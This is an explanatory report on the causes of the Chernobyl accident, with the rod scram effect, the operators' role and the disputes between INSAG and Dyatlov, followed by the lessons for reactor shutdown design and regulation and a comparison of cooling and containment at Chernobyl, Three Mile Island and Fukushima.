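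The operators did not know about any of this. They had learned that the margin was for keeping the power evenly spread, and the operating procedures did not mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin from some 4,000 measurements. When the margin fell too low, no alarm sounded and the reactor did not shut down automatically. An operator was supposed to notice and then shut down the reactor, using a system that was already weak.

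INSAG's members pointed out that the margin is a poor measure of safety. Many different arrangements of rods can add up to 15, and a quick shutdown depends on whether the tips of the absorbers are already where neutrons are plentiful. They concluded that the arrangement at Chernobyl would have compromised the emergency shutdown even with properly designed rods.

The Shteynberg commission also described how a reactor could reach a similar state without anybody breaking a rule. In its scenario, a reactor at full power, with a margin of 26, automatically cuts its output to 200 or 300 megawatts because of trouble on the grid. Xenon then builds up, and within about an hour the margin could fall below 15. Any shutdown after that, automatic or manual, could have led to the same accident.

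### The warnings of 1975 and 1983

An accident at Leningrad 1 on 30 November 1975 damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The staff had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15. *The Accident and the Safety of RBMK-Reactors* (1996), by the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, calls the accident the forerunner of Chernobyl and describes its cause as a local surge in reactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel.

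Some of the people responsible evidently did not believe this. In 1976 a commission of the ministry in charge of the reactors concluded that the emergency shutdown had to act quickly enough to offset the reactivity from boiling after a pipe break. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but none was built before 1986. The ministries did raise the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8% to 2% and add automatic controls for local power. This helped for a while, but the void effect climbed back towards +5 beta as the richer fuel burned. Nobody told the operators at other plants why the Leningrad accident had happened.

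Experiments revealed the rod effect in November and December 1983, during the startup of the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also revealed it at Chernobyl 4, the reactor it later helped to destroy. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that a shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods to remove the lower water column and, until then, limiting how many rods could be fully withdrawn.

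In February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor told the other organisations and the RBMK plants that it intended to set such a limit, allowing at most 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and requiring the rest to be at least half a metre into the core. The institute never imposed the limit or changed the rods. According to the IAEA, many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

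The proposed limit might not have been enough anyway. The Shteynberg commission calculated that an operator could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. In February 1977 the designers had already proposed a better change, which was to have an emergency signal also drive in the short rods from below. This would have put absorber exactly where the graphite was adding reactivity. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, never received this change.

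By the end of 1983, the people responsible for the design knew about both the large void effect and the positive scram effect. They had not calculated how bad the combination could be, partly because this required three-dimensional models of the neutrons and the cooling water together, which Soviet institutes did not have until shortly before the accident.

### The night of 25–26 April

The accident began with a safety test. If a large pipe broke and the plant lost outside electricity at the same time, the pumps that fed water to the reactor would need another source of power. The designers wanted to use the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off and can still drive a generator. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that this worked, and earlier tests at the plant had failed.

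An electrical engineer wrote the test programme, and the plant treated the test as purely electrical. But as GRS explains, the test used four of the main circulation pumps as the load on the generator. As the turbine slowed, these pumps would slow too and send less water through the core.

The programme called for a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. Operators began reducing the power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached 1,600 megawatts, half of full power, before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the programme required. INSAG does not think this affected the accident. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to keep supplying electricity, so the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10.

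The delay gave xenon time to build up and then partly disappear. When a reactor's power falls, iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into xenon, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy the xenon. Operators have to withdraw rods to make up for the lost reactivity. The calculated margin dropped to 13.2 at 07:10, although the program had left out 12 of the rods. By 23:10 the margin was back to 26.

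At 00:28 on 26 April, with the power at about 500 megawatts, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power collapsed to around 30 megawatts. Accounts differ on whether the operator made a mistake or the equipment malfunctioned. The staff pulled out more control rods to offset the growing xenon, and by 01:03 they had steadied the power at 200 megawatts. They could not raise it much further and decided to run the test at that level. No rule at the time set a minimum power for the reactor.

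The operators also had limited information about where the core was producing power. Below 10% of full power, the automatic controls that used detectors inside the core did not work. The remaining detectors were outside the core, all at mid-height, so they could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom. The IAEA notes that controlling the reactor in these conditions could take up to 1,000 manipulations an hour.

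By 01:07 all eight circulation pumps were running, instead of the usual six. The heavy flow left hardly any steam in the core, so nearly all of the void effect was still to come. The water entering at the bottom was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would make steam first in the lower core, where the displacers were about to add reactivity. Nobody in the control room knew the reactivity margin. A calculation after the accident, using data recorded at 01:22:30, put it at six to eight rods.

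| Time | What the instruments and logs recorded |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | The turbine's steam valves close, and four of the eight pumps begin to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency button, and the rods start down |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms indicate that the power is too high and rising too fast; it has passed 530 megawatts |
| 01:23:47 | The flow from the other four pumps drops by 40% |
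| 01:23:49 | Pressure rises in the space around the fuel channels, a sign that at least one has burst, and the rod drives lose power |
| 01:24 | The log notes severe shocks; the rods have stopped before reaching the bottom |

The staff had earlier blocked a trip designed to shut down the reactor as soon as the second turbine stopped. The procedures required this at such low power, although the first Soviet account treated it as a fatal error. Leaving the trip active probably would not have helped. It would have sent the same rods into the same core at 01:23:04, and INSAG thought this might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds sooner.

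In the Shteynberg commission's reconstruction of the last few seconds, the power surged in part of the lower core until some of the fuel broke into fragments. The hot fragments turned the surrounding water to steam and burst their channels. The steam lifted the heavy plate above the core, which jammed the rods about halfway down, before the absorbers could reach the place where the accident had started. Three or four damaged fuel assemblies would have been enough to lift the plate, since the reactor's partial containment could cope with only about two burst channels at once. As the cooling system emptied, the water throughout the core turned to steam and the full void effect took hold.

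### What started the excursion

INSAG concluded that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor", but that nobody knows for certain what started the rise in power. Nobody has established why the operator pressed the button, though it may have been in response to something alarming or just to end the test as planned.

The Shteynberg commission argued that pressing the emergency shutdown button started the accident. During the pump rundown, the flow through the core fell by only 10 to 15%, and Soviet and American calculations suggested that this added very little reactivity. The commission also cited a recorded signal, which it took to mean that the automatic control rods were not moving in to hold the power down. That signal lasted only until 01:23:30, so it does not cover the last ten seconds before the button was pressed.

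The Kurchatov Institute had reached a similar view in 1986, after comparing 13 possible explanations with the recorded data. These included sabotage, hydrogen explosions, broken pipes, and pumps that had stopped moving water because it was boiling inside them. Only the explanation involving the rod displacers was consistent with the data. This is fairly strong evidence, partly because the institute shared responsibility for the reactor and had little to gain from blaming its design.

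GRS gives a different sequence, in which the falling water flow had already started a slow rise in power and the rods made it worse. In its timeline, the automatic rods were fully inserted from 01:23:10, which would mean they were already acting to hold the power down. GRS also published a calculation in which a falling flow could make the reactor prompt-critical even with a margin of 30 rods, though later and with a lower peak. If this is right, following the margin rule would not have been enough to prevent such an accident. But the calculation assumed that the flow fell by 0.8% per second, roughly twice the average rate in the Shteynberg commission's account.

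The institute that had designed the rods also thought that something else must have contributed. It calculated that the rods did push the power into the lower core, but that the local surges were too small to break the fuel. It suggested failing pumps or steam entering the core from below. The commission rejected this conclusion because the results were so sensitive to the starting conditions. In another group's model, changing the initial power distribution by 20% raised the power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting level, and the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of breaking up from 5 to 40.

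The 1991 working group compared three independent three-dimensional models. In each, the reactivity dropped for about a second after the shutdown button was pressed, then rose as the power moved downwards. But the power peaked at 3.5 times its initial value in one model, about 9 times in another and about 80 times in the third. None of them reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. The models are therefore good evidence that the shutdown could raise the power, but much weaker evidence that it did so fast enough to explain the accident by itself.

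INSAG's members doubted that it mattered much for safety whether the flaw in the rods had been the final cause of the accident. A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident in a reactor in this condition, and the flaw needed correcting either way.

### A later simulation

Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, tested the rod effect with a Monte Carlo program, which follows many simulated neutrons one at a time. They modelled a block of nine channels, seven with fuel and two with control rods, and treated the core as if it extended sideways forever. They compared fully withdrawn rods with rods that had just started to enter, first without xenon and then with xenon in the upper half of the core.

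| | *k* with rods withdrawn | *k* with rods starting in | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No xenon | 1.2509 | 1.2466 | −0.34% |
| Xenon in the upper half | 1.2370 | 1.2419 | +0.40% |

The simplified block has a much higher *k* than a reactor running at steady power, so only the change in each row matters. The statistical error in each value is about 0.0002, too small to explain the change of sign. Xenon in the upper half leaves few neutrons there for the absorber to capture, while the graphite enters a region with many.

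The size of the increase is less reliable. Control rods occupy two of the model's nine channels (22%), compared with about 11% of the channels in the real core, so the model probably exaggerates the rods' effect in either direction. The model also distributes xenon differently from the Soviet reconstruction, in which xenon was concentrated in the middle of the core, with power peaks above and below it. Even the model's increase is less than 1 beta, so the rods could have made the reactor prompt-critical only in combination with boiling.

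Mercier and colleagues simulated 40 hours of automatic control in a separate model of the core's full height. When the controller could use only rods from above, the average neutron level swung between 58% and 140% of its starting value as xenon moved the power up and down the core. Adding rods from below made the level steadier. This fits the operators' difficulty in holding the power level, although the simulated controller was simple and moved rods in 10-centimetre steps.

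The team also tried to explain why a few seconds passed between the button press and the explosion. They assumed that the first rise in power put 1 gigajoule of heat into about 5 tonnes of liquid water, fast enough to raise its pressure from 8 to 200 megapascals. In the simulation, this sent a shock wave along the fuel channels at 2,000 metres per second. They conjecture that the shock broke about half of the channels where they joined the steam drums. The water in the broken channels would then have flashed into steam, losing about 85% of its density within a second, and the void effect would have raised the power until the reactor exploded.

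This part is much more speculative than the rod calculation, because the authors chose the initial gigajoule instead of deriving it from the movement of the rods. They note that if the water had already contained 14% steam, the pressure would have reached only 35 megapascals. For the final excursion, they assumed a reactivity 4 beta above the prompt-critical level. They calculated a peak of about 99,000 megawatts, some 30 times the reactor's full power, and a total release of 165 gigajoules. They cite two earlier estimates, 42 and 837 gigajoules.

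## 1986–2026: what was learned from Chernobyl

Four months after the accident, Soviet scientists presented the first published account of it at a meeting of experts in Vienna. They said that boiling water had fed a runaway rise in power, and they blamed the operators for an extremely improbable combination of broken rules. They did not mention that the emergency shutdown could add reactivity. INSAG found the explanation plausible and largely repeated it in its 1986 report, INSAG-1, without looking for alternatives. INSAG-1 did warn that a report written so quickly would probably contain errors.

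According to INSAG-7, the IAEA group's second report, Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest that the rods were involved. In late 1986 several groups tried to reproduce the published rise in power with their own models. The Soviet data showed that the power had peaked near the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less used and boiling therefore had less effect. Some analysts found that boiling alone could hardly explain such a fast rise, so they looked for another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the positive scram effect at a conference in 1987.

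In 1991 the Shteynberg commission compared unit 4 with the Soviet safety rules in force when it was designed. Designers could depart from those rules only if they listed each departure and the state supervisors authorised it. The commission found no such list for unit 4, although the design broke several rules. Because no departures were officially recorded, nobody wrote operating instructions that compensated for them and matched how the reactor behaved. One of the bodies that approved the plant's safety report in 1975 was then a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

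The commission still thought that staff mistakes had set off the accident, but it blamed the design for making the consequences so disastrous. It also cited psychological studies that found the Chernobyl staff were "no better, but no worse" than those at other Soviet plants, so it is hard to blame the accident on an unusually reckless shift.

### Which rules the operators broke

INSAG-7 withdrew or qualified most of the violations in INSAG-1.

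| Alleged violation | What INSAG concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though one should have; INSAG-1 had relied on what Soviet experts said in conversation |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this, and did |
| Blocking the trip for the loss of both turbines | Procedures required this at low power |
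| Disabling the trip for low water in the steam drums | The trip still worked at a lower water level, though the staff should have reset it |
| Running all eight pumps at once | No document forbade this, but the flow through some pumps was too high |
| Letting the reactivity margin fall below 15 rods | A real violation, and more dangerous than INSAG-1 had realised |

INSAG still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". Its most serious charge was that they changed the test on the spot, going ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not get the power back to the planned level. By then the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned for the test, and INSAG thought they should have stopped while someone evaluated the change. It also criticised them for running the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling disconnected. This did not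 affect the accident, but it suggested a rather lax attitude to safeguards among the staff and in their procedures.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, was in the control room that night and decided to stay at 200 megawatts. He received a radiation dose of around 600 rem, which is often fatal, and spent almost four years in prison. He had a personal interest in who was blamed, but he also knew the reactor well. In Nuclear Engineering International in November 1991, he admitted that the staff had overlooked the fall in the reactivity margin but called the design "the sole reason" for the accident. Soviet rules required warning signals when a reactor approached the limits of its protection system, and an automatic shutdown in an emergency. He argued that if a low margin could cause a disaster, the designers should have provided both.

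Dyatlov thought INSAG-7 was still wrong, and Nuclear Engineering International published his reply in September 1995. INSAG had said that the low margin made the void coefficient much more positive. Dyatlov cited a 1993 article by N. Laletin, in which a change of 25 rods in the margin changed the void effect by 0.5% in reactivity. On this basis, by letting the margin fall from 15 rods to about 8, the operators added 0.14% to an effect that was already 2.5 to 3%, which made them responsible for only about a twentieth of it.

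At Chernobyl, the fall in the operating reactivity margin strengthened the void effect. It also meant that inserting the control rods in an emergency, already a weak way to shut down the reactor, at first added reactivity. The low margin was therefore a major cause of the accident, even though the operators could not have known why it mattered so much.

Dyatlov's defence of the change to the test is weaker. He wrote that he had originally chosen 700 megawatts because he expected to test some steam valves first, and that 200 was enough for the turbine test. But INSAG objected that nobody had reviewed the change, and he did not really answer that.

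He had a better reply to the idea that the operators should have called off the test. Calling it off at the last moment would have meant pressing the same shutdown button, which would have destroyed the reactor anyway. Stopping at 00:28, when the power collapsed, would probably have been safer. By his account, the margin was still 24 rods at midnight, and the staff had not yet pulled out most of the rods.

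Dyatlov, who witnessed the accident, also wrote that the control room was calm and that the operator pressed the button to shut down the reactor at the end of the test. He cited two other witnesses. If this is right, no emergency prompted the shutdown, which supports the view that the rods started the rise in power. He added that operators had occasionally seen high-power alarms just after earlier emergency shutdowns, and had dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. He gave no dates or records, so this is hard to check. If it is true, the defect had been setting off alarms before the accident.

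### Safety culture

More broadly, INSAG blamed a lack of "safety culture", a term it had coined in INSAG-1 for the safety regime that a nuclear plant should have. In 1992 it extended the criticism to the people who designed, built and regulated Soviet reactors. It argued that safety culture starts with national law, which defines who is responsible and who has the authority to enforce the rules, and then depends heavily on managers' attitudes.

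The term "safety culture" is vague, and after an accident it is easy to conclude that the culture was bad. INSAG's specific findings are more useful. It judged that an independent review would surely have exposed the design's flaws, and that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.

Information about known problems also went to the wrong places or nowhere. Dyatlov wrote that a commission had recommended three changes in 1976, after the accident at Leningrad: a lower void coefficient, different control rods and a fast emergency shutdown system. These became the main repairs after 1986.

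### Repairs to the RBMK

INSAG-7 and the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, list much the same changes.

| Defect | Repair |
|---|---|
| Losing all the water added 4 or 5 beta of reactivity | 80 to 90 fixed absorbers; fuel with 2.4% uranium-235 instead of 2%; a normal margin of 43 to 48 rods instead of 26 to 30 |
| Rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core and added reactivity there | New rods with longer absorbers and no column of water beneath them |
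| Rods took 18 seconds to go in | Insertion in 12 seconds |
| The reactor had no fast shutdown rods | 24 extra rods that remove at least 2 beta in under 2.5 seconds |
| Operators could not see the reactivity margin | A numerical display in the control room |
| Staff could bypass trips with jumper wires | A ban on bypassing the emergency protection at power, and a bypass that needs two keys |
| The reactor was unstable at low power | A minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation |

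The fixed absorbers reduce the void effect but waste neutrons, so the fuel has to be richer. Together with the larger margin, they cut the effect of losing all the water to about 1 beta. The fast rods can remove twice that in 2.5 seconds, so they should be able to overcome even a complete loss of water.

To maintain this improvement, plants have to keep accepting less energy from each load of fuel than they could get. The Shteynberg commission traced the original void effect to the wish to maximize that energy. INSAG warned that if plants used the richer fuel to keep each assembly in the reactor longer, plutonium would build up and the effect would grow again.

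INSAG had not checked the repairs itself and introduced most of them with phrases such as "INSAG has been told", perhaps because of its experience in 1986. According to the World Nuclear Association, however, tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed the speed and strength of the fast rods.

Dyatlov thought that the repairs still left too much to the operators. Each fixed absorber takes the place of a fuel assembly, so there was no room for enough of them, and operators had to make up the difference by keeping a margin of at least 30 rods. He also saw little point in the 700-megawatt minimum, because by his estimate the original reactor was most dangerous at any power up to about 40% of full power, or some 1,300 megawatts. But he also cited a 1990 figure from the Kurchatov Institute showing that, after the repairs, a rise in power at 200 megawatts had a slightly negative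 overall effect on reactivity. The minimum makes more sense if the repaired reactor was only barely stable below it.

Between five and seven RBMKs, all in Russia, will be running at the end of 2026. The World Nuclear Association counts eight, but that includes Kursk 2, which closed in 2024. The association's table also lists Leningrad 3 as closing in 2025 and Leningrad 4 in 2026, unless their licences are extended.

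### The lessons in today's design rules

The most basic lesson is that a shutdown system must reduce power from its first movement, in every state the reactor can reach. The idea predates 1986. Dyatlov quotes the head of development for the RBMK's control system as writing that moving a control element in one direction should not add reactivity at one moment and remove it at another.

The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) sets out the current international requirements. They would rule out the 1986 design, although they do not mention the first movement of the rods. A plant must be able to shut down in normal operation and in accidents, fast enough to keep the fuel within its limits, and then stay shut down even when the core is at its most reactive. Designers must also prevent "cliff edge" effects, in which a small deviation causes a large change in the condition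 of the plant. The difference between a margin of 15 rods and a margin of 7 is an example.

A second lesson is that shutdown must not depend on operators keeping a margin they cannot easily see. The IAEA standard requires designers to prevent operator actions that could compromise the protection system. Instruments must confirm that the shutdown equipment is in its required state, and staff must get a clear indication of any bypass during testing or maintenance. The standard also calls for separation between protection and control, which the RBMK lacked because operators used the same rods for both.

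The standard requires at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems, one of which must be able to keep the reactor shut down by itself. It does not explicitly require both to be fast, so a plant can qualify with two fast systems, as in a CANDU plant, or with control rods backed up by slow boron injection, as in American reactors.

The other two lessons are harder to turn into design rules. The people at risk must be told about known defects, and somebody independent must check the design. For computer-based safety equipment, the standard does require an assessment by experts independent of both the designer and the supplier. But no design rule could have made the Soviet institutes tell the operators at Chernobyl about the results from Ignalina.

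These requirements do not bind IAEA member states, though some countries have written them into their own regulations (Johnson and Duchac, 2017, *The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide*). They are mainly for water-cooled plants on land, and designers of other reactors have to apply them "with judgement". The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026) sets out a full revision of the standard to cover gas-cooled, metal-cooled, molten-salt and transportable reactors. The agency planned to start drafting in late 2026 and to publish in 2031, so companies may build some of these reactors before the new standard exists.

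### Backing up digital protection systems

One software error could disable every channel of a digital protection system, so many plants have a "diverse actuation system", a second system that can trip the reactor or start emergency cooling if the main one fails. The IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) describes how countries design these systems and states that there is no consensus on how much diversity is enough.

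Different kinds of diversity protect against different mistakes. A backup built from hardwired electronics protects against a software error in the main system, but if both systems follow the same faulty specification, both will do the wrong thing. Using different signals in the two systems helps with some such errors. Separate design teams also help, but less than one might expect, because experience shows that designers tend to make similar errors.

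The operating record suggests that faulty specifications are a concern. The IAEA report cites a study in which most potential common-cause failures did not involve software. Maintenance and human performance problems were more common, and faults often arose because people had misunderstood what the plant needed. Chernobyl fits this pattern. Its rods moved as their designers intended, so a second computer sending the same rods into the core would not have helped.

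Designers usually set the backup to act slightly later than the main system, so that operators can tell what has happened. The backup can have a less strict target for failure on demand because it should rarely be needed. Its target for spurious trips may have to be just as strict as the main system's, since an unnecessary shutdown disrupts the plant whichever system causes it. A backup also makes the plant and its procedures more complicated, which gives people more chances to make mistakes, so the report recommends keeping it simple. Many backups share sensors, valves or rods with the main system, and extra electronics do little good if the shared equipment fails.

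### The American dispute of 2026

After Chernobyl, the NRC concluded that its regulations needed no immediate changes. It pointed out that American plants had strong containment buildings, strict limits on operating in unstable conditions and emergency plans for the surrounding population. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accepts in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* (2026) that this argument has some validity. But he thinks the government is now removing the safeguards on which it rested.

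Lyman's main example is containment. In 2018 the NRC decided that new reactors not cooled by ordinary water could have a "functional" containment, in which other design features, such as the coating on the fuel, hold in the radioactive material. In March 2026 it issued a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming without a conventional containment building. Lyman argues that such buildings are valuable because nobody fully understands how new designs will behave in an accident. He also considers the Natrium vulnerable to rapid rises in power.

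He is also worried about the regulator's independence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and speed up licensing. A separate order set a goal of getting three new test reactors running under the Department of Energy by 4 July 2026.

Supporters of these changes argue that the old rules made nuclear power slow and expensive without making it much safer. In his order to the NRC, Trump accused it of guarding against the most remote risks without regard to cost. Supporters of functional containment argue that a regulator should judge how much radioactive material could escape, whatever structure holds it in. A thick concrete building makes sense for a water-cooled reactor because a broken pipe can release a lot of high-pressure steam. Sodium reactors operate near atmospheric pressure, so they do not have this problem, although sodium can burn.

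The comparison with Chernobyl is weakest on shutdown, since Lyman does not argue that the Natrium's rods could raise its power or that the NRC has stopped requiring a reliable way to stop the reaction. His point is stronger on which accidents designers have to consider. Soviet reviewers left rapid rises in reactivity out of their safety analysis, apparently because they thought them too unlikely. Under an NRC rule issued in March 2026, applicants can use a "systematic risk evaluation" instead of a full probabilistic assessment to choose which accidents to analyse, and Lyman says the NRC has given no guidance on how to do this evaluation. Every regulator has to exclude some accidents as too unlikely, but doing so is riskier for a new type of reactor with little operating history.

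A construction permit does not allow a company to run a reactor, so the NRC can still demand changes before it issues an operating licence. Lyman doubts that it would. His example is the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor that X-energy wants to build in Texas. By his account, the company's own analysis shows that the fuel could exceed its maximum safe temperature by several hundred degrees, and a years-long testing programme has only just begun. If the results are bad, the NRC would have to order a very expensive containment for four finished reactors or refuse to let them run. Chernobyl 4 is a discouraging precedent, because its staff destroyed it during a test that should have been done before it went into service more than two years earlier.

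## 1979–2026: cooling and containment after shutdown

Control rods can stop the chain reaction but not the decay heat, which comes from unstable fragments that fission leaves in the fuel. If nothing carries this heat away, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material.

BYU's *Nuclear Safety*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives a standard approximation for the heat:

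*P*/*P*₀ = 0.066 × (*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²)

Here *P*₀ is the power before shutdown, *T* is how long the reactor ran, and *t* is the time since it stopped, with both times in seconds. For a reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, *T* is about 31.5 million. An hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600. The two terms are 0.194 and 0.032, and 0.066 times their difference is 0.0107. The fuel is still producing about 1.1% of full power, or 32 megawatts.

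| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

One hour after shutdown, the reactor's decay heat can still boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. A few ordinary pumps can replace that water, but they must run for weeks, whereas a scram only has to work for a few seconds.

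According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, formulas like this one tend to overstate the heat, by up to a factor of two, and work best for the first few days. For better figures, engineers add up the heat from about 800 kinds of fission product. According to Yoshida's *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (2021), the Japanese and American standards for decay heat agree closely but rely on the same measurements, so both could contain the same error. Researchers who measured the heat directly in fuel that had cooled for 24 to 258 days found that a detailed calculation had underestimated it by about 10%.

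### Three Mile Island: a good trip and a melted core

On 28 March 1979 the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island 2, a pressurised-water reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically in about a second, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. A relief valve opened correctly to limit the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Indicator lights had similarly misled the staff at NRX in 1952.

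The emergency cooling pumps also started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and feared filling it completely. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in October 1979 that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

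In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was at 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that at full power, the core could well have been uncovered. The company and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

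Containment worked much better. Steam reacted with the hot metal around the fuel to make hydrogen, which burned inside the containment building within the first ten hours and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. The building held, even though the utility and the NRC had agreed during licensing that hydrogen would not be significant for weeks after an accident.

Some gas did escape, mostly through pipes that carried reactor water to an auxiliary building outside the containment. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

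### Fukushima: losing power an hour after shutdown

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started. A tsunami arrived less than an hour later and flooded most of the generators, switchboards and batteries. By the formula above, each of the two larger reactors was then producing about 25 megawatts of decay heat. The plant had several generators, but most were in basements near the sea, so a single flood disabled nearly all of them, a common-cause failure.

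Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose into pipes inside a tank of water, condensed and flowed back into the reactor by gravity. But when the control power failed, the electronics signalled the valves in those pipes to close. The designers had intended this as a fail-safe, because a loss of power could accompany a broken pipe, which would need sealing off. The signal was not the only problem, because the operators had been switching the system on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was off when the tsunami hit.

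A valve on a cooling pipe should be closed if the pipe has broken and open if the core is overheating, so whichever position the designer chooses for a loss of power will be wrong in some accidents. Shutdown rods mostly avoid this difficulty because a rod is usually safest fully in.

The three cores at Fukushima Daiichi largely melted within two or three days. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that it took about ten weeks to confirm this. After the Three Mile Island accident, people there believed for months that no fuel had melted.

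### How containment works, and when to open it

The simplest form of containment is a large, strong building that can hold the steam from a broken pipe. A typical one has reinforced concrete walls at least a metre thick. Operators periodically pump it up to about five times atmospheric pressure and measure how fast air leaks out.

Boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima have a smaller containment that relies on pressure suppression. Pipes carry escaping steam into a pool of water, where it condenses and takes up far less room. This works well for a sudden burst of steam, but not for hydrogen, which does not condense. The pool also gradually heats up unless something cools it.

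The RBMK also had pools for condensing steam, but it had several separate enclosures instead of the single containment used in other reactors. Each enclosure could handle only a break within its own space. The reactor space could handle only about two burst fuel channels because of the width of the pipes leading to the pools. The IAEA explains that the fuel channels were welded to the 2,000-tonne plate above the core, so steam that lifted the plate would also tear apart every channel that was still intact. Once its limit was exceeded, this containment made the accident much worse by turning a few broken channels into more than 1,600.

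Any containment will break at some pressure. If decay heat keeps raising the pressure, operators must either hold the radioactive material in and risk a rupture or deliberately release some of the gas. A rupture could be much worse because operators can't choose when or where it happens. But a planned release certainly exposes people to some radiation, so operators have a strong reason to wait and hope that cooling returns.

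Operators at Fukushima had trouble venting even after they decided to do it. The vent valves needed electricity and compressed air, so workers had to open some by hand in the dark, near dangerous radiation, or bring in portable equipment. Hydrogen leaked into the upper parts of the reactor buildings and exploded in two. A third explosion damaged unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor. The containment of unit 2 apparently ruptured early on the fifth day.

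A filtered vent makes the decision easier. It passes the gas through water, sand or metal fibres, which catch most of the iodine and caesium but not gases such as xenon. Several European countries fitted such filters after Chernobyl. After Fukushima the NRC ordered American plants with similar containments to install vents that would work in a severe accident, but in 2015 it decided not to require filters, largely because its analysis found too little benefit to justify the cost.

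A vent is also an extra hole in the containment, and a valve that opens by mistake would release material. Some designs use a disc that bursts at a set pressure without power or a command. Once it has burst, only a separate valve can close the line again, and that valve can also fail or be left in the wrong position.

A containment building that keeps in radioactive material during an accident must still be opened eventually. In July 1980, more than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators released about 43,000 curies of krypton from the building as part of the clean-up.

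### What each accident released

The table combines figures for Three Mile Island from the President's Commission with figures from *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, by the French regulator ASNR. ASNR adapted its figures from estimates by a United Nations scientific committee. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion radioactive decays per second. Percentages are shares of what was in the cores.

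| | Three Mile Island 2 | Chernobyl 4 | Fukushima 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Worked | Raised the power | Worked |
| Cooling | Operators cut it back | Lost in the explosion | Lost with the power supply |
| Containment | Held, with leaks through pipes | Cover lifted | Leaked, and one apparently ruptured |
| Iodine released to the air | About 0.0006 PBq | About 1,760 PBq (60%) | 120 PBq (2%) |
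| Caesium-137 released to the air | None detected | About 85 PBq (30%) | About 10 PBq (1.3%) |

Japan's Ministry of the Environment, citing the same UN committee, gives containment as one reason why Fukushima was so much milder than Chernobyl. This is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of containment because the shutdown also helped. Chernobyl's core exploded during a runaway chain reaction, and its graphite then burned in the open. Fukushima's cores had been shut down before they melted, so much less energy was available to throw fuel into the air.

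Fukushima is better compared with Three Mile Island, because in both accidents the reactors tripped correctly and the fuel then melted. Fukushima released about 200,000 times as much iodine, a difference far too large to be explained by three reactors melting instead of one. At Three Mile Island, the operators restored cooling within a day, and water in the building trapped most of the iodine that escaped the reactor. At Fukushima, the loss of cooling raised the heat and pressure, which damaged the containment. A long enough loss of cooling can cause containment to fail, so the two are not independent, although engineers describe them as separate layers of protection.

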